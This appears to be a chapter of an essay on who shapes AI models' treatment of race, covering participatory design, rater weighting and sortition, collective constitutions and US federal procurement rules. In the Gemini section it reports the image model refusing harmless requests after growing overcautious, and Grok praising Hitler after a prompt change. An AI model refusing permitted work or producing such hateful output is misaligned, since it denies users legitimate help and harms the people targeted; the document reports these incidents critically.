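In 1969 the American planning expert Sherry Arnstein ranked citizen participation on an eight-rung ladder, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She put consultation in the middle, among the forms of tokenism, because officials who ask for opinions can still ignore them. The same scale applies to AI. In consultation, a company asks for opinions and then makes the decision itself. In co-design, outsiders help shape the system while it can still change. With control, the community decides what happens to the data or the system,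 including whether the system gets built at all.

Google's Equitable AI Research Roundtable is a serious form of consultation. It has run since 2019 and meets monthly, according to *The Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR)* (Smith-Loud, Smart and colleagues, 2023). Google pays the members, who come from universities, research organisations and non-profits. Product teams show them how a tool works, including its known failures, and ask which harms to fix first. The results include discussion summaries and adversarial datasets, which contain inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour. The roundtable has no veto and no formal place in Google's AI governance system, although that system refers teams to it.

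The paper describes the roundtable as community-based, with the aim of centring the voices of historically marginalised groups. Its first members included professors of law and education, the director of an NGO and several directors of research. Many of them may combine lived experience with academic training, as the organisers wanted, but they closely fit Táíwò's description of who gets into the room. The Google staff who run the roundtable also evaluated it themselves, together with people who sit on it. An outsider would want a list of the members' recommendations and what each product team did about them.

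In *Participatory AI Considerations for Advancing Racial Health Equity* (2025), Parker, Vardoulakis and two colleagues, all at Google, found the same reliance on go-betweens in research on designing health AI with people outside the research team. They searched the ACM Digital Library, a large collection of computing papers. Of 167 results, 14 met their criteria, and they added 11 others for context. Few papers involved racial minorities in deciding what a tool should do or whether it should exist. Researchers often let community leaders or other proxies speak for the people concerned. Parker and colleagues object that proxies cannot fully speak for the people who use the system and supply its data, because the proxies do neither.

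They identify eight gaps in this work and want communities to help set research agendas and policies, beyond the usual tasks of collecting and labelling data and designing applications. Co-design also needs to last, but many projects bring people in for only a workshop or two, usually after the researchers have decided what problem they are solving.

Parthasarathy and Katzman describe a project in Pittsburgh that shows what can happen when residents help shape a technology. Computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University went to community meetings and heard from people living near a polluting factory, whom officials had ignored for lack of data. The scientists built a system that combined residents' reports of smells with video of the smokestacks and readings of air quality and wind, and revised it in response to residents' comments. The Environmental Protection Agency agreed to review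 the factory, and within a year its owner announced that it would close. Parthasarathy and Katzman acknowledge that this way of working may be slower and harder to scale. A chatbot's hundreds of millions of users, for example, cannot meet in a hall as a factory's neighbours can.

Queer in AI is closer to control, because queer people who work in the field run it, mostly as volunteers and without a fixed hierarchy. They have helped applicants pay graduate school fees and pressed conferences to let transgender authors correct their names on old papers. In a 2023 case study, the organisers also discuss where they have fallen short of their principles. At one of their workshops, participants considered bias bounties, in which companies reward people for finding harmful behaviour in a model. They questioned whether the bounties would work and who would own them. The resulting paper, *Bound by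 the Bounty* (2023), argues for community ownership. Queer in AI controls its own programmes, but no company has given it control of a major model.

Examples of communities controlling their own data are easier to find. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected Māori-language recordings from its own community, used them to build speech recognition, and kept the data under a licence that requires any use to benefit Māori people. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues discuss this case in *Power to the People?* (2022) and warn that companies can use participation to make a system look legitimate without giving participants any more power.

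Mona Sloane and colleagues made that charge in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), and called the practice "participation-washing". They point out that much of the participation in machine learning is work. Raters participate whenever they label an answer, often for low pay and without any influence over the guidelines. If labeling counts as participation, a company could truthfully report that thousands of Black people took part in making its model, even if none of them could change the guidelines.

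The charge is fair against a company that advertises its consultations but cannot name anything they changed. It is less convincing against all consultation, because advisers without a veto can still point out failures that engineers missed, and a company that has to answer for its product in court has some reason to keep the last word. Sloane and colleagues' argument does rule out treating the number of participants as evidence that a community had influence.

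### Assistants built on Black sources

Some Black entrepreneurs have chosen to build their own assistants instead. John Pasmore founded the startup Latimer, named after the Black inventor Lewis Latimer. In December 2023 it announced a licensing agreement with the New York Amsterdam News, the city's oldest and largest Black newspaper. Elinor Tatum, the paper's publisher, told WNYC Studios in 2024 that Latimer was training its model partly on the paper's archives, which go back to 1926. The terms are confidential, and Tatum expected to renegotiate them. Latimer hoped to start with historically Black colleges and universities.

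Tatum's best example is the 1989 Central Park jogger case. Courts convicted five Black and Latino teenagers of attacking a White woman, then threw out the convictions in 2002. Tatum says the Amsterdam News covered the case very differently from other papers. If asked how the public saw the case, a model that learned about 1989 mainly from the city's tabloids might well repeat their assumption that the teenagers were guilty.

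The influence of such an archive depends greatly on how it enters the system. If each weekly issue since 1926 held 50,000 words, the whole archive would hold about 250 million. In a pretraining corpus of ten trillion words, that is one word in 40,000, which would probably change the model's output very little. The archive would have more influence if it were used in a later round of training, or if the system looked up relevant articles for each question. Tatum spoke of "training", a word people use loosely for all three methods, and did not say which base model Latimer builds on.

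More is publicly known about Aisha, from the non-profit Onyx Impact and its partner Chromatics AI. Golden's *Aisha AI Plans to Be the Next Game Changer for Black Journalist* dates the first version, a web chatbot, to early 2025. In March 2025, Axios' *Digital Green Book fights misinformation targeting Black communities* described an Onyx Impact question-answering tool that drew on Black media and civil rights organisations such as the NAACP and the Legal Defense Fund. The Aisha app followed on 25 June 2026. Onyx Impact's founder, Esosa Osa, told Golden that Aisha's sources include universities and publications such as The Atlanta Voice, The Washington Informer and The Root.

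Mohamed Mann, Chromatics AI's technical chief, said at a demonstration covered by The Washington Informer that the makers train Aisha on simulated conversations from Onyx Impact, not on users' conversations. When Aisha searches the web, it gives priority to Black outlets. For more complicated questions it uses Anthropic's Claude, which Mann described as a "second brain". The makers have not said publicly which model answers the other questions.

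Onyx Impact controls the simulated conversations and the order in which Aisha consults its sources, which counts as control of one layer of the system on Arnstein's ladder. Anthropic still chose the texts Claude learned from and the principles it follows, and those choices affect Aisha's answers to the hardest questions.

At the demonstration, Osa asked Aisha and ChatGPT how to talk to a son about dealing with the police. Both answers emphasized a specific protocol for how to behave. The main difference was that Aisha answered as if the user were Black, which saves a Black parent from having to explain but would be wrong for other users. Kia Sims of Onyx Impact told AFRO, a Black newspaper, that other platforms treat the White perspective as the default and that Aisha is "Black forward, but not exclusive".

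Mann claimed that giving priority to Black media is how the makers "guarantee" that they don't misinform people, but no choice of newspapers can guarantee that, since papers make mistakes and models misread them. Mann also spoke of avoiding outlets that don't support the Black community, which is a different standard from accuracy. Osa makes the more modest claim that Black journalists will have a better view of the Black community than "generic white media", so Aisha should look to them first. This is close to standpoint theory, and the same reply applies. Thomas Sowell is Black too, and a user who asks about the causes of the wealth gap might not hear his explanation from an assistant that turns first to these publications and organisations.

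Nobody seems to have published an independent test of either assistant. Much of the coverage of Aisha comes from Black news outlets, and Aisha uses one such outlet, The Washington Informer, as a source. A useful test would put the same questions to Aisha, to Claude with an ordinary web search, and to Claude with a search that favours Black outlets. Judges would then compare the answers without knowing which system produced each one. Comparing Aisha with the second version of Claude would show whether Onyx Impact has built something that a change of search settings could not provide.

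### How people judge a model trained on Black and Latino data

Assistants like these may also face prejudice. *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2026, *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*) reports five main and eight supplementary studies on whether people think of AI as having a race. In the first study, 459 American adults, with equal numbers of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic participants, matched six technologies, such as chatbots and self-driving cars, to a racial group. On average, they chose White for 72 percent of them.

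A list of races prompts people to pick one, so the researchers gave another 465 people an empty text box. These participants named a race for 75 percent of the technologies, and 71 percent of those answers were White. The pattern did not depend on the participant's own race. In another study with a "no race" button, people who chose a race were still more likely to choose White. That check matters because people often take a neutral option when they have one. Scientific American reports an experiment in which participants chose a robot for various workplaces from six colours, and about half the choices were silver or teal instead of a skin tone.

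In *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds*, Dolan (2026) reports the finding most relevant to Latimer and Aisha. Participants gave less intellectually demanding work to systems described as trained on data from Black and Latino adults than to identical systems described as trained on White or unspecified data. Since the systems were the same, the description must account for the difference. Participants who associated AI with Whiteness also tended to trust its recommendations more.

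In an earlier experiment, Atkins, Brown and Dancy had participants play a version of the stag hunt, a game in which players do best by cooperating, with an AI agent. They told participants that the agent had been trained on Black people, on White people, or on nobody in particular. White participants' performance varied with what they had been told.

People who download Aisha because it uses Black sources might react differently from these participants, but no one appears to have studied them. A college or an employer choosing an assistant for everyone could rate Aisha lower because of the Black sources its makers advertise. A large company's model could also get lower ratings if the company announced that it had trained the model on more writing by Black and Latino authors, even if the answers had improved.

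## The case for a representative public

People who favor consulting a representative public object mainly that nobody elected the community advisers or the specialists. Companies pick the advisers, and specialists owe their authority to their training. A developer that decides how a model will answer questions about the racial wealth gap is choosing on behalf of everyone who asks, so on this view a fair sample of the public should have a say.

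Random selection gives no side an advantage, even though nobody elects the people chosen. Courts choose jurors in much this way, and some governments use it for larger questions. In 2016 Ireland convened 99 randomly chosen citizens to discuss its abortion law, among other subjects. They recommended changing it, and voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. The philosopher Iason Gabriel similarly argues that AI developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair instead of trying to find the true moral theory and program it in. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) draws on this idea in its method for training models on rules from the public.

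The argument works better for values than for facts, since a representative sample can share the common mistake about *Shelley v. Kraemer*.

### How weighting works

People who sign up for online rating work rarely match the population. A developer can correct for this by giving some raters more weight than others:

weight = share of the population / share of the sample

Suppose a group makes up 13 percent of the population, roughly the Black share in the United States, but only 50 of 1,000 raters. To give the group 13 percent of the influence, each of its raters gets a weight of 0.13 / 0.05 = 2.6, and every other rater gets 0.87 / 0.95, or about 0.92.

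Unequal weights make the overall result less precise, because it depends more on a few people. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted raters who would give the same precision:

effective sample = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

The effective sample size in this example is about 881, which is a small loss. But the developer's estimates for the group still come from only 50 people. If half of them call a remark insulting, the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 percentage points. If most of the 50 are students, weighting multiplies those students' influence by 2.6 but adds no older raters.

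Oversampling means recruiting more members of a small group than its share of the population would give. With 300 members of the group and 700 other people, the weights would be about 0.43 for group members and 1.24 for everyone else. The effective sample size would hardly change, at about 879, but the margin of error for the group would fall to about 6 points.

### Recording who the raters are

Weighting is possible only if developers know who their raters are, and most public preference datasets omit this information. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) created *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to help supply it. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the online platform Prolific. For the United Kingdom and the United States, they aimed for at least 300 people each, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they set quotas so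 that no region would dominate. The full sample still had too many White, Western and educated people.

Participants first filled in a survey about their background, described their values, wrote the instructions they would give a model, and scored how much various qualities mattered to them. Then they held up to six conversations: two on any subject, two related to their values, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and continued with the model they liked best. Kirk and colleagues gave them no guidelines on what a good answer was. The dataset links each of the 68,371 scores to the profile of the person who gave it, so other researchers can work out what would have happened with different raters.

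Nearly everyone wanted factual answers. But when participants scored how important it was for a model to reflect their own values, the average was 54 out of 100, and scores varied widely. Some people apparently don't want the influence that the democratic argument would give them. Preferences between models also varied by region. One of Mistral's models ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and one of Google's ranked four places lower among Americans.

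Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe HUMAINE, a much larger test for comparing models. All three work for Prolific, which also supplied the participants, so the company has an interest in showing that the choice of participants matters. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom and divided them by country and one other trait into 22 strata, such as Black Britons or American Republicans. Each stratum supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so small groups were heavily oversampled.

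Each participant chatted with two unnamed models at once, then chose the better one or declared a tie, overall and on four qualities. Petrova and colleagues estimated a general skill score for each of 28 models, with adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. They then averaged the adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the census population.

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a Mistral model, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55.

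The small difference between ethnic groups may not hold for answers about race, because participants chose their own topics, most often health, sport and technology. To find out, researchers would have to ask about race. On trust, ethics and safety, 65 percent of comparisons ended in a tie, against 10 percent for the overall choice. Petrova and colleagues suggest that open-ended chats may not bring these qualities out.

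### Letting the public write the rules

A representative sample of the public can write the principles that a model follows instead of rating its answers. Anthropic had already used a method it calls Constitutional AI to train Claude on its own list of principles, with an AI model as the judge. Huang and colleagues, from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, asked the public for a different list.

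The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match by race because they depended on a survey company's tools for tracking demographics. They also left out people who had not read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used a version of Polis, an online tool for voting "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and could add their own statements after 30 votes. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, including one that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and another that it should address historical injustices.

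Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. To choose among these, they used software that sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement then received a score:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

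Suppose 90 percent of the larger group and 40 percent of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 73 percent of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.36, the product of the two groups' rates of agreement. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 percent in each. Huang and colleagues chose this rule to guard against a "tyranny of the majority".

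The resulting constitution has 75 principles and shares about half its ideas with Anthropic's own. It puts more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. It omits the starting statements about marginalised communities and historical injustices. It also omits a participant's proposal to keep the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion out of AI training, which had low overall support. Anthropic's list includes a principle on reducing microaggressions, slights such as "You're so articulate". The public's list has general language against racism but does not mention microaggressions.

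Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model with the public's principles showed less bias on all nine dimensions of BBQ, the multiple-choice test of stereotypes, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The bias results are encouraging, but part of the improvement may have come from principles that discourage claims without good evidence. The BBQ questions in this test gave too little information to answer, so an unbiased model should say that it cannot tell. The same caution may explain why the public model declined to answer more political survey questions, which made its answers slightly less like those of Americans across the range from very conservative to very liberal.

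Anthropic later added a principle on disability from this project to the constitution for Claude 3, but it did not adopt the whole list.

### What OpenAI asked and changed

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares people's judgments with the company's existing Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They did not read the Model Spec. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

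People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The agreement rate partly reflects how the reasoning model interpreted the Model Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation.

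Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants also showed substantial support for political content tailored to particular people and for erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the tailored political content because of the risk of mass political targeting and put off the change on erotica. It had good reason to worry about targeting, a risk participants could not have judged from single answers. But by Arnstein's ladder this was consultation, since OpenAI decided which opinions to act on and did not show participants the final proposals. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it is still investing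 in collective alignment.

A later release shows how a summary of public opinion can lose minority views. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria that the same participants had written or rated for each prompt. The full version keeps about 15 criteria per prompt, including contradictory ones. The core version usually keeps four highly rated, compatible ones. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted it to explain the Islamic context. The core version omits the request for Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects "the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

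### Choosing raters by lottery

A developer could also draw raters by lot, as Ireland did for its assembly. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested this on PRISM's existing ratings. Sortition is the selection of decision-makers by lottery. Their method has four steps:

1. They set quotas for a panel of 145 people, based on the make-up of the American adult population. The quotas covered ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each could be off by up to a tenth of its target.
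2. An algorithm called LEXIMIN designed a lottery over the panels that met every quota. It makes the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.
3. For the "Hard Panel", they drew one panel and trained a model only on its members' preferences.
4. For the "Soft Panel", they kept all 1,394 raters who had usable preferences and weighted each by their chance of selection.

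In the earlier example, a panel of 100 would need 13 of the group's 50 raters and 87 of the other 950, so a member of the group would have a 26 percent chance of selection and anyone else about 9.2 percent. These chances are in the same ratio as the weights above, 2.6 and 0.92. An algorithm is needed because the panel has to meet seven sets of quotas at once.

Sana and colleagues trained with DPO. Its loss is a number that falls as the model comes to favour the answers that raters preferred. If L_i is the average loss over rater i's comparisons, and π_i is that rater's chance of selection, the two objectives are:

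Hard Panel loss = (1/145) × sum of L_i over the panel's members

Soft Panel loss = (1/145) × sum of π_i × L_i over all raters

Averaging within each rater first means that a rater who made 200 comparisons has no more influence than one who made 20. The Soft Panel loss equals the Hard Panel loss averaged over many draws of the lottery.

To test the models, Sana and colleagues used the public constitution from Huang and colleagues' project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each of the 75 principles, then ranked the models' answers. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the version trained on the full pool lost to the Hard Panel version 61.8 percent of the time and to the Soft Panel version 52.0 percent of the time. The order was the same for two smaller models.

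Representation alone can't easily explain the difference between the two panels, since both aim at the same demographic balance. The Hard Panel had 5,737 pairs of answers, while the full pool had 57,750. With the same number of training steps, the Hard Panel model went through its data about 20 times and the full-pool model only twice. Sana and colleagues tested whether this repetition mattered by training the Hard Panel model for fewer steps. It still came first, by a slightly smaller margin, but it would still have repeated its data about 12 times. One lucky draw could also have produced a good panel. A comparison with several panels of 145 raters drawn without quotas would help identify the cause.

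The experiment provides even less evidence about race. Only two of the 75 principles mention race, so at most 80 of the 3,000 questions came from them. Only 56 of the 145 panel members belonged to PRISM's American study group, and 27 were in the British one. The quotas counted ethnicity but not country, so a Black Briton could fill a Black American's place. The panel also never met. Its members had rated answers separately in 2023, without the discussion that distinguishes a citizens' assembly from a poll.

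### Outvoted on questions about themselves

Even a perfectly representative sample can leave a small minority outvoted on questions about itself. Suppose a representative sample of 1,000 raters, 130 of them Black, judges whether "You're so articulate" is insulting. If 90 percent of the Black raters and 30 percent of the others say yes, "insulting" loses by 622 votes to 378, and the label goes against the judgment of nearly all the Black raters. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises this concern about the public constitution, describing the process as a kind of majority rule.

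Group-aware consensus protects groups whose members vote alike on many statements, and a racial minority may not be one of them. Suppose Black participants make up 13 percent of each of two voting groups, and all of them reject a statement that everyone else accepts. The statement scores 0.87 × 0.87, or about 0.76, and passes. If the two groups were Black and non-Black participants instead, it would score zero.

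PRISM provides some evidence of this problem. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of 100 people from the American sample, let each panel choose its favourite model, and calculated how well that model suited everyone. All-White panels appeared to choose slightly better than representative ones for the population as a whole, but their choices left non-White people worse off. No model could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular one had only a 45 percent chance of being an American participant's first choice when it appeared alongside three others.

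Defenders can answer that people agree more than this objection assumes. In Huang and colleagues' project, the vote on the typical statement was about as one-sided as 88 to 12. But many statements were as general as "The AI should be fair", and people who agree on that may disagree about a particular remark. The 12 percent could be scattered across the population or come largely from one group. Huang and colleagues did not break the votes down by demographic group, partly to protect privacy.

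Oversampling would reveal such a pattern, because it gives a reliable picture of what a minority thinks. But it does not change the outcome if the developer then weights each group back to its share of the population and counts votes. The developer has to use the information, for example by keeping a separate score for each group or by choosing another aggregation rule such as jury learning.

Reserved seats change the outcome. New Zealand has kept seats in parliament for Māori since the 1860s, and a developer could likewise reserve seats on the panel that rates each answer. If the developer picks five raters at random from a representative pool, about half of all answers will have no Black rater. With the figures above, a majority of the five will call the remark insulting 28 percent of the time. If two of the five seats go to Black raters, that rises to 57 percent. The drawback is that people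 no longer have equal influence, and somebody must decide which groups a question concerns. For the sentence calling Israel a racist state, both Jews and Palestinians could claim the reserved seats.

A third reply is that some rights should be beyond the reach of any vote. The Supreme Court stopped courts from enforcing racial covenants regardless of whether most homeowners liked them. A developer could likewise forbid a model to rank job applicants by race, whatever a sample of the public thinks. This protects minorities best when the rule is clear. A right against discrimination does not settle whether the bank's credit-score rule is discriminatory, so someone would have to interpret the right. In a democracy, that is the job of judges, who are specialists with authority from a public process that no AI company has.

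### Which population counts

A sample can only be representative of a particular population. Huang and colleagues chose American adults, while OpenAI and Kirk and colleagues recruited across many countries. The choice of population can matter more than the sampling method. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so a faithful world sample of 1,000 would include about 40 Americans, perhaps five of them Black. It would also include about two people from Senegal, so nearly everyone judging an answer about Black Americans or Senegalese people would be an outsider.

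National samples include more people who know the local history, and they allow for racial categories that differ between countries. HUMAINE, for example, had to use different ethnic groups for the United States and the United Kingdom. But a national majority can be the main threat to a minority. Many people in Myanmar regard the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority, as illegal immigrants from Bangladesh, and a representative sample of the country might well prefer a model that said so. A world sample would probably treat the Rohingya more fairly.

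A sample of the public can include people whom a model affects but who don't use it, such as a job applicant whose CV an employer's software screens. A company might prefer to sample its own users, since they are the people it serves, but that would leave these people out. It could also reinforce gaps in how well the model serves different groups. If the model serves speakers of African American English badly, fewer of them will use it, and they will then have less say in improving it.

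OpenAI has raised the possibility of offering different sets of defaults to people with different values. A developer could also consult different populations on different questions, asking Americans how to word an answer about segregation and Senegalese people how to word one about polygyny.

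## The case for political neutrality

Reserving places for Black raters means selecting people by race before learning what they think. Some people object to that on principle, and they also object to its purpose. Americans disagree about what racial fairness requires, so in their view a developer that chooses sources and raters to advance equity builds one side's position into a tool that everyone uses.

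### Accuracy first, and people as individuals

The best-known statement of this view is Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed in July 2025. In it, he warns that models become less accurate when developers build "ideological biases or social agendas" into them. The order's main target is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), the usual American term for programmes meant to include more people from underrepresented groups and treat them better.

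A newspaper can take a side on such programmes because its readers know its leanings and can buy another paper. Someone who asks a chatbot about the programmes gets an even-toned answer and can't see whether the rating guidelines favoured one side. Supporters of neutrality therefore want developers to judge answers by whether they are true, and to leave contested political judgments to the user.

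The colour-blind side of the dispute among scholars of racism holds that institutions should treat people as individuals, an idea that has gained ground in American law. In 2023 the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that universities must judge applicants on their experiences as individuals, which could include how race had affected their lives. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women probably broke an 1866 civil rights law that bars racial discrimination in contracts. Rating is usually paid contract work, so an American company that reserved some of it for Black people might face a similar lawsuit.

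Applying Roberts' distinction, a developer who needs raters for the remark "You're so articulate" could instead ask applicants whether a manager has ever said it to them and what they made of it. Most of those selected might well be Black, but the developer would have chosen them for what they know. This method doesn't work for insults the developer has never heard of.

### Gemini's pictures of people

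Advocates of political neutrality most often cite an example from February 2024, when Google let users of its Gemini app create images of people. When asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, Gemini produced a racially diverse group, and it added non-White people to pictures of America's Founding Fathers (MobileSyrup, 2024). Google paused the feature within three weeks.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, apologised in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). According to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*, he gave two causes: Google had worked to make Gemini show a wide range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had become far more cautious over time and refused harmless requests.

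Trump's order describes the same kind of error, without naming Google, and blames a model "trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". Google's account supports much of this, since the company deliberately adjusted the model to show more variety and false pictures followed. But Raghavan describes a failure to think of obvious cases, not a decision to rewrite history.

Google's original aim is also easier to defend than the pictures. A user who asks for "a doctor" hasn't specified a race, so the system has to choose one. If 70 percent of the doctors in its training pictures are White and it always draws the typical doctor, every doctor it draws will be White. Someone who cares only about accuracy would want to correct that. Google's mistake was to apply the correction to requests for historical figures whose race was already known. A historian would have caught this, and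 so would almost anyone who tried "Founding Fathers" before the launch. The episode shows that a second goal can override accuracy, but better testing would have prevented the mistake without requiring Google to give up that goal.

Attempts to remove a political slant can go wrong too. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on the social network X. xAI apologised and blamed instructions that it had since removed.

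### Balancing the raters' politics

A milder form of the view accepts that raters' backgrounds matter and asks developers to include a range of political opinions. Duarte and other social scientists, including Jonathan Haidt, made a similar argument about their own field in 2015. They thought social psychology had so few conservatives to object that researchers no longer noticed when a survey question or hypothesis assumed a liberal view.

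This argument is very close to standpoint theory, and it is hard to accept such reasoning for race but not for politics, or the reverse, without explaining the difference. One possible difference is that conservatives, unlike Black Americans, have not been an oppressed group, but that matters more to the argument from fairness than to the one from knowledge.

American online panels tend to lean liberal, and small panels make the imbalance worse. If 10 percent of a pool is conservative, 59 percent of randomly drawn five-person panels will have no conservative member. If 40 percent is conservative, only 8 percent of panels will have none.

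In a study described by Harrison (2025) for Stanford's business school, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors showed about 10,000 Americans answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw the answers as leaning left on average, and when the researchers prompted models to be more neutral, more users trusted them. This is good evidence about trust but weaker evidence about accuracy. A true answer can still strike people as left-leaning, because the facts on some questions favor one party.

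OpenAI has moved some way towards the milder view. In *Intellectual freedom by design*, it reports feedback sessions with users and civil society organisations "across the political spectrum". These sessions count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. OpenAI also leaves open which political spectrum it means. A panel with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats would have no special insight into an answer about Roma in France or caste in India.

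### The two federal principles

In the 2025 order, Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI".

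The second principle has large exceptions. It bars developers only from intentionally encoding partisan judgments, and it permits judgments that the user asked for or can readily find out about. Suppliers can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, a specification or test results. A company that told its model to favour the structural account of racism could arguably comply with that part of the rule by publishing the instruction, but it would still have to explain how the model was a neutral tool.

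The order is less neutral than its principles. Its definition of DEI lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the suspect concepts but includes no comparable concepts from the right. Suppose a model answers a question about the racial wealth gap by reporting Derenoncourt and colleagues' finding that unequal conditions after Emancipation kept the gap open. An official might see that answer as accurate economic history or as an example of systemic racism. Supporters could reply that the order targets models that assume such concepts, and that truth-seeking requires reporting published research. I think that is the better reading, but Trump's own remarks did not help it. On the day of the signing, Michigan Public (2025) quoted him promising "truth, fairness and strict impartiality", while Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quoted his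 complaint about "woke Marxist lunacy".

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, turned the order into instructions in December 2025. In memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), the office's director, repeated both principles but left out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every supplier of a language model for four things:

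- the acceptable use policy, which explains what customers may do with the model
- model, system or data cards, which summarise training, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

If the planned use calls for it, agencies may also request system prompts, the kinds of output that safety filters block, the methods and results of bias tests, and details of any training steps that affect how factual the answers are. They can also ask about changes a company made to satisfy a foreign government and about any training or development abroad, which would presumably cover raters in another country. Vought's list does not include the raters' race or politics, or the guidelines they worked from, although it is only a set of examples. An agency could therefore follow the memorandum fully and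 learn almost nothing about whose judgment shaped the model.

The memorandum excludes national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and it lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### How the contract clause changed

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the federal government, so the wording of its contracts affects many suppliers. It published a first draft clause on AI, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), in March 2026 and a second draft in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two drafts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), by a FedScoop reporter, quotes the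 version that followed.

| Version | Effort required | Wording on ideology |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | "commercial efforts" | No manipulation in favour of dogmas "such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" |
| June 2026 draft | Contractor must "ensure" compliance | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogma", including through the selection of training data |
| Clause effective 19 October 2026 | "reasonable efforts" | No such ban, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

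The June draft came closest to regulating the choice of sources. A developer that added thousands of Black newspapers to a training corpus might have had to show that it wanted better coverage of Black history and had no ideological purpose. The same choice could have complied with the rule or broken it, depending on the developer's reasons.

*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) names Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics of the draft clause and lists the "unbiased AI principles" among the industry's complaints. GSA then removed most references to those principles, along with the ban on encoding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must now use reasonable efforts to design, train and configure a model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty.

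The government can still run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and unsolicited ideological content, and it can suspend a model at any time. If it ends a contract for cause, the contractor may have to pay the cost of removing the model, up to 25 percent of the value of the affected order.

GSA's test for unsolicited content could work in simple cases. If a federal employee asks for the median wealth of Black and White households, a model that gives both figures and then argues for reparations has added an argument the employee didn't request. But one official might consider a sentence on housing discrimination useful context, while another might consider it ideology. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people".

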